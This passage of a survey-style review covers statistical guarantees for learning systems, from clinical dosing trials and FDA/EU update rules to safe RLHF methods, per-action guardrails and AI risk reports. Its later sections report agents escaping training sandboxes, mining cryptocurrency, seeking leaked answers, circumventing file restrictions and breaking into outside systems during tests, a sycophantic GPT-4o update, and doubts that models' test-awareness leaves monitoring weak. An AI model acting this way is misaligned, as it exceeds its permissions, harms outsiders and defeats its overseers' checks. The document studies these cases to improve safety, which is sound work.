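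If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would, at these rates, let through eight or nine unsafe ones and stop about 275 safe ones. Real errors may be subtler than extreme doses and therefore harder to catch. The doctors looked longer at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but they checked the patient's chart and monitor no more often.

The clearest hint that clinicians might want something like a certificate comes from a study of a different drug, the antibiotic vancomycin. *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* describes interviews with 13 hospital pharmacists about software for dosing it. It reports that the software's dose differed from the pharmacists' in 88 of 104 cases, and that in 69 of those they kept their own. One of their reasons was that the software gave no index of risk. But they also distrusted such software generally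 and thought it missed important clinical information, and a bound computed from the same data would not fix either problem.

### Systems that reached patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) went further than the sepsis researchers and used their system to treat people. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes how they trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. One part of the system predicts how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin, and another uses those predictions to plan doses. The training also rewards the system for staying close to doctors' usual doses.

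The researchers then tested the system in stages of increasing risk. On 40 past cases, its doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.18 units on average, less than junior doctors' doses did (1.46) but more than senior doctors' (0.95). Doctors next assessed its recommendations for 20 patients at the bedside. Finally, the system guided the treatment of 16 patients for five days. A doctor could reject any dose, and the doctors accepted 90.2 percent.

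Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last day. The share of time in the target range rose from 61 to 86 percent, and time below it stayed at just over 1 percent. But there was no control group, and the patients had been admitted to get their blood sugar under control, so many of them would have improved under ordinary care. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with 16 patients, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate is still about 17 percent. The policy appears to have been frozen during the trial, since Wang and colleagues describe training it on past records and mention no updates from the trial patients.

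Oralytics, by contrast, kept learning during its trial. Trella, Zhang and colleagues designed it to encourage people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, and describe it in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024). An electric toothbrush recorded participants' brushing, and twice a day the algorithm decided whether to send a message to their phone. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) gives the details of the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each of the 79 participants took part for 70 days, so the algorithm made about 11,000 decisions, and it updated its policy every week. Everyone received messages from the algorithm, so this phase could not show how much it helped. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

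The team first ran a pilot with ten people and built an automatic monitoring system, which is the main example in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). The algorithm depended on brushing and app data from outside companies' systems, so a lost connection could leave it without that data. The monitoring system checked whether the algorithm was working as designed and, when it found such a fault, triggered fallback procedures chosen in advance. This check could not replace a policy certificate, because software can work as designed and still learn to send messages at useless times.

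| | Evidence | People treated | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician (2018) | Old records | None | Frozen |
| Insulin dosing (2023) | Five-day trial without a control group | 16 | Apparently frozen |
| Oralytics (2023–2024) | 70-day trial without a control group | 79 | Updated weekly |
| Vasopressin rule (2025) | Old records | None | Frozen |

Only one of the four systems learned from its participants, and it could do the least damage, since a badly timed message about brushing is only a nuisance. None of the four systems produced a valid bound on its next policy's return before each use.

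### What regulators require before an update

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would make weekly updates impossible. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

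A plan has three parts: the changes the maker intends to make, the procedure for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the risks. The procedure should specify the test data, the performance measures and the criteria an update must meet. The maker should not release an update that fails. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, so it does not rule out a system that keeps learning. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, and the maker then tests each update without another FDA review.

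This is close to High Confidence Policy Improvement, which keeps the old policy if a candidate fails the test. A device maker could propose a lower confidence limit as the criterion. The guidance recommends statistical tests but does not prescribe a bound or failure probability. It applies to a version of the device, not to the policy for the next patient.

Testing every update would require a very large number of patients. Suppose a maker updates a treatment policy every week for a year and wants at most a 5 percent chance that any of the 52 tests is misleading. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating each policy's return to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, would take about 380 new patients a week, even if all of them received the policy under test. Oralytics had 79 participants in total. Fewer updates, or updates that change only a few decisions, would be much easier to test.

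The European Union's AI Act also allows for changes specified in advance. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, which generally includes software that recommends treatments. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the maker specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also describe the measures that keep the system compliant as it changes.

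Article 15 also requires the makers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A dosing system could create such a loop by withholding a drug from one group of patients and then learning from records in which that group never receives it. Article 9 requires testing before a high-risk system goes on the market, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. This is the nearest the Act comes to a statistical bound, but the maker chooses the threshold, and the Act does not require a new certificate before each action.

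These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set their start date as 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. Existing European rules on medical devices apply in the meantime.

### Why hospitals rarely use online learning

Hospitals rarely use even policies that stay fixed after training, so a lack of guarantees for changing policies cannot be the main reason they rarely use systems that keep learning. The AI Clinician and the vasopressin rule were both fixed, so researchers could have tested each in a single trial without new theory. Nagendran and colleagues note that few AI systems of any kind that support clinical decisions are in use in hospitals.

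Poor data explain more. The AI Clinician had 750 states and 25 actions, and its records averaged about 14 steps. That gives an average of about 13 observations per combination of state and action, and many combinations had far fewer. With 13 observations, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 38 percentage points on the probability of a single transition. A valid certificate would almost certainly have covered the entire range of possible returns, which would have been a useful warning but no reason for a hospital to run the policy.

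The records are also messy. In the AI Clinician's second database, the developers found more than 10,000 different labels for prescriptions of one vasopressor. Some laboratory values that the system used would not have reached a doctor in time. The system's lead developer now also doubts whether survival is always the right goal, and no bound on the return can correct a wrong goal. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that sepsis is sometimes part of the end of life, and that systems trained to count every death as a failure may push doctors towards aggressive treatment that only prolongs suffering.

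Randomised trials need many patients. If 40 percent of patients die and the vasopressin rule lowers the odds of death by 19 percent, a trial would need about 3,000 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the rule reduced deaths by only 5 percent, in line with the earlier trials, it would need about 18,600. A certificate from old records could help researchers choose which policy to test in a trial, but with so few matching records it could not replace the trial.

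Liability and workflow are harder to weigh, because none of these studies measures how often problems with either stop a project. *Artificial intelligence in health care* uses the AI Clinician to examine who should answer for harm when clinicians have less control over a decision and understand it less. A certificate would not settle that question or remove workflow problems. The vasopressin rule, for instance, covers only when to start one drug, while doctors adjust several treatments at once.

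Quality guarantees matter more once a frozen policy has proved effective and its makers want it to keep learning. A trial of 3,000 patients may show that one version is safe, but the next version is a different policy, and nobody can repeat the trial every week. The FDA's plans already have a place for a statistical test of each update, but for treatments as dangerous as those for sepsis, researchers do not yet have a test that is both valid and feasible with the number of patients available.

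## What can be guaranteed for language models that learn?

A language model can do most of its exploring where nobody is at risk, whereas a dosing system that keeps learning has to try its doses on patients. The policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action is a piece of text or, for an agent, a command to a software tool. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

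A language model explores mostly by chance. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so its answers to the same prompt vary. If it solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 8 percent in 8 attempts and 47 percent in 64. Without a correct answer, the update has nothing to reinforce, so developers want many varied answers. But the same randomness produces unwanted actions. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 episodes, it will do so about 100 times in a million episodes of training. If that action raises the score, the updates will make it more common.

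The danger depends on what the actions can affect. An answer that only a grading program reads cannot hurt anyone. An agent with tools can delete files or send messages, so developers normally train it in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the systems it will use later. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls sandboxing non-negotiable. Only the finished product may act on live systems, and a person should then confirm any irreversible action. Some developers also train on feedback from their product's users, who then receive each new policy directly.

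### When the sandbox leaks

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME agent, describes a containment failure. ROME learned to carry out programming tasks by running code. During training, it tried to reach the company's internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. None of these actions was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

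The first warning came from a firewall, not the training curves. The team suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker until they compared the alert times with the training logs and found that the agent had started the actions itself. A return certificate would probably have missed the problem too, since an agent can solve its task and mine cryptocurrency in the same episode. A cost budget would have helped only if somebody had thought to count such actions as a cost. The team then built training tasks with tempting unsafe shortcuts and examples of safe solutions. This may make the behaviour rarer, but it doesn't bound how often it happens.

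Agents can also do damage by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes DeepSeek's training infrastructure, reports that agents' ordinary commands and mistakes caused failures in the training systems. Other agents looked for leftover answers to their tasks, and one agent tried to get around a restriction that engineers had placed on access to certain files. A sandbox that contained the last policy may not contain the next one, because training can make the agent better at getting out.

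Testing a model before release does not avoid this risk, since a test can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The independent evaluator METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests of its Claude Mythos 5 model by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests that were meant to run offline but had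 internet access because of a configuration error.

Methods that approve a policy by running it in a laboratory assume that the laboratory is sealed.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

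Before its release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including most of those for behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. However, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions. It completed the release on 25 April, saw by 27 April that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version the next day.

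The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| | Main reward | User rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If user ratings make up 25 percent of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.675 and the flattering one 0.60. At 50 percent, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70. The flattering answer scores higher once ratings make up more than 40 percent. Two changes that each shift 25 percent of the weight to user ratings would therefore pass if tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

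The update could well have passed a statistical test with a valid δ too, if the test had measured how much users liked the model. *TAME*'s rule that no category may fall too far would have helped only if sycophancy had been one of the categories. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the metrics look good.

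OpenAI used the old version as a fallback policy, but switched to it after users had been talking to the new policy for days. SOOPER switches to its fallback before taking an action that might exceed the budget.

### Keeping every training policy within limits

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the constrained Markov decision process to language models. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. A refusal to explain how to commit a crime may be unhelpful but harmless, so a single preference would mix up the two judgements. The workers also labelled each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model then learned to score helpfulness, and a cost model learned to score harm, with positive costs for harmful answers.

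The researchers first wrote down the constraint that they really wanted, a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. They considered this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's answers rather than the cost of each answer, so many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies the constraint with d = 0. The user can raise d to make the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model in three rounds, and human judges found it both more helpful and less harmful than before. But like other Lagrangian methods, Safe RLHF can exceed even the average limit while it adjusts its penalty.

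HC-RLHF added a test of the finished model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also requires every policy that runs during training to respect the limits. Its method, ZO-LBPG, uses no reward model. Instead, it changes the model's parameters slightly in random directions, and people judge whether the answers got better or worse. "Zeroth-order" means that the method chooses parameter updates using only these comparisons. Since people see answers from the slightly changed models, those models have to be safe too.

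The method maximises

helpfulness + η · Σ log(marginᵢ)

where marginᵢ is how far the model's average harmlessness lies above the required minimum for constraint i. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, so the method pushes the model away from the boundary. The strength of this push is η divided by the margin. With η = 0.1, it is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01.

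A large step could still cross the boundary. The method therefore estimates each margin from people's judgements, uses the lower end of the confidence interval, and limits the step so that no margin can shrink by more than half in one update. All the policies in T updates, including the slightly changed ones, stay within the limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ.

The proof needs a starting model that already meets every limit with room to spare. It also needs a known relationship between the hidden scores and people's preferences, for example that 73 percent of judges prefer an answer that scores one point higher. The designer must know how quickly the averages can change as the parameters change. Finally, whenever the model is close to several limits, some small change must move it away from all of them at once. This last condition could fail if making answers less toxic always made them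 more deceptive.

The researchers compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, an earlier method that adjusts a penalty. In an artificial problem with six states and three constraints, about two thirds of ZPGPD-HF's policies broke a limit during training, while none of ZO-LBPG's did. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with an initial helpfulness score of 2.39, three times with each method.

| | Training policies over the limit | Worst margin | Final helpfulness |
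|---|---|---|---|
| ZPGPD-HF | 43.5 percent | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| ZO-LBPG | None | +0.025 | 2.74 |

ZO-LBPG thus achieved about 64 percent of the earlier method's gain in helpfulness without ever going over the limit.

The evidence that the method stays safe in practice is empirical, as it was for SPIBB, because the error bounds in the proof are far too wide to explain these results. In the artificial problem, the largest possible total score is 6.7 and the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52, but with the number of judgements used there, the proof's formula gives a possible error of more than 1,000 for each margin. The experiments must have used much narrower intervals.

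The method also needs a very large number of judgements. The researchers froze the language model's roughly three billion parameters and trained an add-on with only eight parameters, yet each run used about 157 million judgements, which a program simulated. A person working full time and spending ten seconds on each judgement would need more than 200 years to make that many. One term in the theoretical bound grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters, so doubling that number multiplies the term by 32.

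Like Safe RLHF, ZO-LBPG limits only an average, so a single answer can still be dangerous.

### A bound for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks individual actions. The guardrail is a separate program that computes an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

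The guardrail considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a prior probability, which the guardrail updates as data arrive, and each predicts how likely the action is to cause harm. One theory is true, but nobody knows which. The average prediction is not a safe guide, because the true theory may be one that currently looks unlikely. But it is very unlikely ever to look extremely improbable. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

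current probability of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior probability

The reasoning is similar to that behind the running score in *Learn then Bet*. If a theory is true, the inverse of its probability does not grow on average, so the chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The guardrail can therefore ignore every theory whose probability has fallen below δ times its starting value, and use the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts.

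Suppose there are ten theories with equal priors and δ is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.005. After some data, theory A has a probability of 0.985 and predicts a 0.1 percent risk from an action. Theory B has a probability of 0.012 and predicts a 30 percent risk. The other eight share the remaining 0.003. The average predicted risk is below 1 percent, but theory B's probability is still above the threshold, so the guardrail sets its upper limit on the risk at 30 percent and blocks the action. If more data reduced theory B's probability to 0.004, the upper limit would fall to 0.1 percent.

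This guardrail is the closest counterpart to a policy certificate for an agent, since it produces a number before each action. No present system can meet all its requirements. The true theory must be on the list, and the designer must know a lower limit on its prior. With a million equally likely theories, the threshold falls to 0.00000005, so a single far-fetched theory could block an action for a long time. Nobody yet knows how to compute the probabilities of theories detailed enough to describe the real world, and someone has to define harm. The guardrail can also block the actions that would have ruled out theory B, as the hospital's rule blocked treatment B.

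### Picking the best of several answers

A much more modest guarantee is already practical. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to each prompt and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. The model does not change, so a car manufacturer could use the method to improve an assistant it rents from another company.

A larger N gives higher scores but not always better answers. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one scoring program, the scores kept rising with N while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Beyond that peak, the extra answers mostly gave the program more chances to pick a wrong one that it overrated.

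The manufacturer would like to use its records of single answers to predict how well each N would work. This is off-policy evaluation, but companies that rent out models often do not reveal the answer probabilities that importance sampling needs. The researchers avoid the problem by using ranks. If a recorded answer scores higher than a share F of the model's answers to the same prompt, and no two answers tie, its weight is

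N · F^(N − 1)

For N = 8, an answer that beats 95 percent of the others gets a weight of 5.6, and one that beats half of them gets 0.06. The manufacturer can estimate F, the fraction of other answers that an answer beats, by sampling more answers from the model and scoring them. The method combines these weights with a model's predictions in a doubly robust estimate.

The safer of the paper's two rules for choosing N computes a lower bound on each candidate's improvement over a single answer, with the bounds set low enough to hold for all candidates at once. The rule picks the N with the highest bound, or keeps N = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chance that the chosen N is worse than a single answer is at most about α, which the user sets. The chance may be higher with few records, because the proof covers only the limit of ever larger samples.

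Large values of N are hard to evaluate because they depend on rare answers. By the rule of thumb for importance weights, 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 2,300 for N = 8 but only 78 for N = 256. In simulations with N = 256, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 94 percent of the time but were 0.46 wide on average. Trusting a faulty reward model gave an average error of 0.37 and intervals that never contained the true value. In a GSM8K test where large values of N lowered accuracy, the safer rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the best estimate.

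The guarantee covers only average performance on what the records measure. It also no longer holds if the company that owns the model updates the model, since the records then describe a different policy.

### Risk reports

None of these methods can yet limit the risk of a catastrophe from a leading model. Developers make a written case instead. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has 186 pages, according to the LessWrong essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In one section, Anthropic argues that misalignment, roughly a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, poses a low risk of catastrophe. It supports this with a series of claims graded in words. For example, it considers severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and has gone unnoticed "very unlikely", and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

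Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based their review solely on the internal version of the report and did no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

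Both documents therefore offer argued judgements. Turning their verbal grades into a bound would require numbers, and different readers would choose different ones. If "very unlikely" means 2 percent and the safeguards fail 30 percent of the time, the risk from this source is 0.6 percent. With 10 percent and 45 percent, it is 4.5 percent. The evidence for separate claims can also be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" grade partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones, and it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both kinds of evidence could be misleading.

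A real statistical bound would need a lot of representative data. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one task in a million leads to a given harm, a developer needs about three million independent tasks without that harm, under the conditions of actual use. Developers do have data on this scale, but the rate of harm varies greatly with the conditions. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training, it found only the four incidents already mentioned, or fewer than one in 100 million. In the UK institute's tests, where models had internet access, about one run in five affected outsiders.

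A risk report does address questions that the formal methods leave out. In its report, Anthropic claims to have considered the right threats, while ZO-LBPG starts from a finished list of constraints. No formula can check whether that list is complete, so a developer with valid bounds would still need to argue that it covers the right threats.

Such an argument also has to be made again for each more capable model, particularly if it depends on the model's abilities being limited. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the same document with much more access to internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
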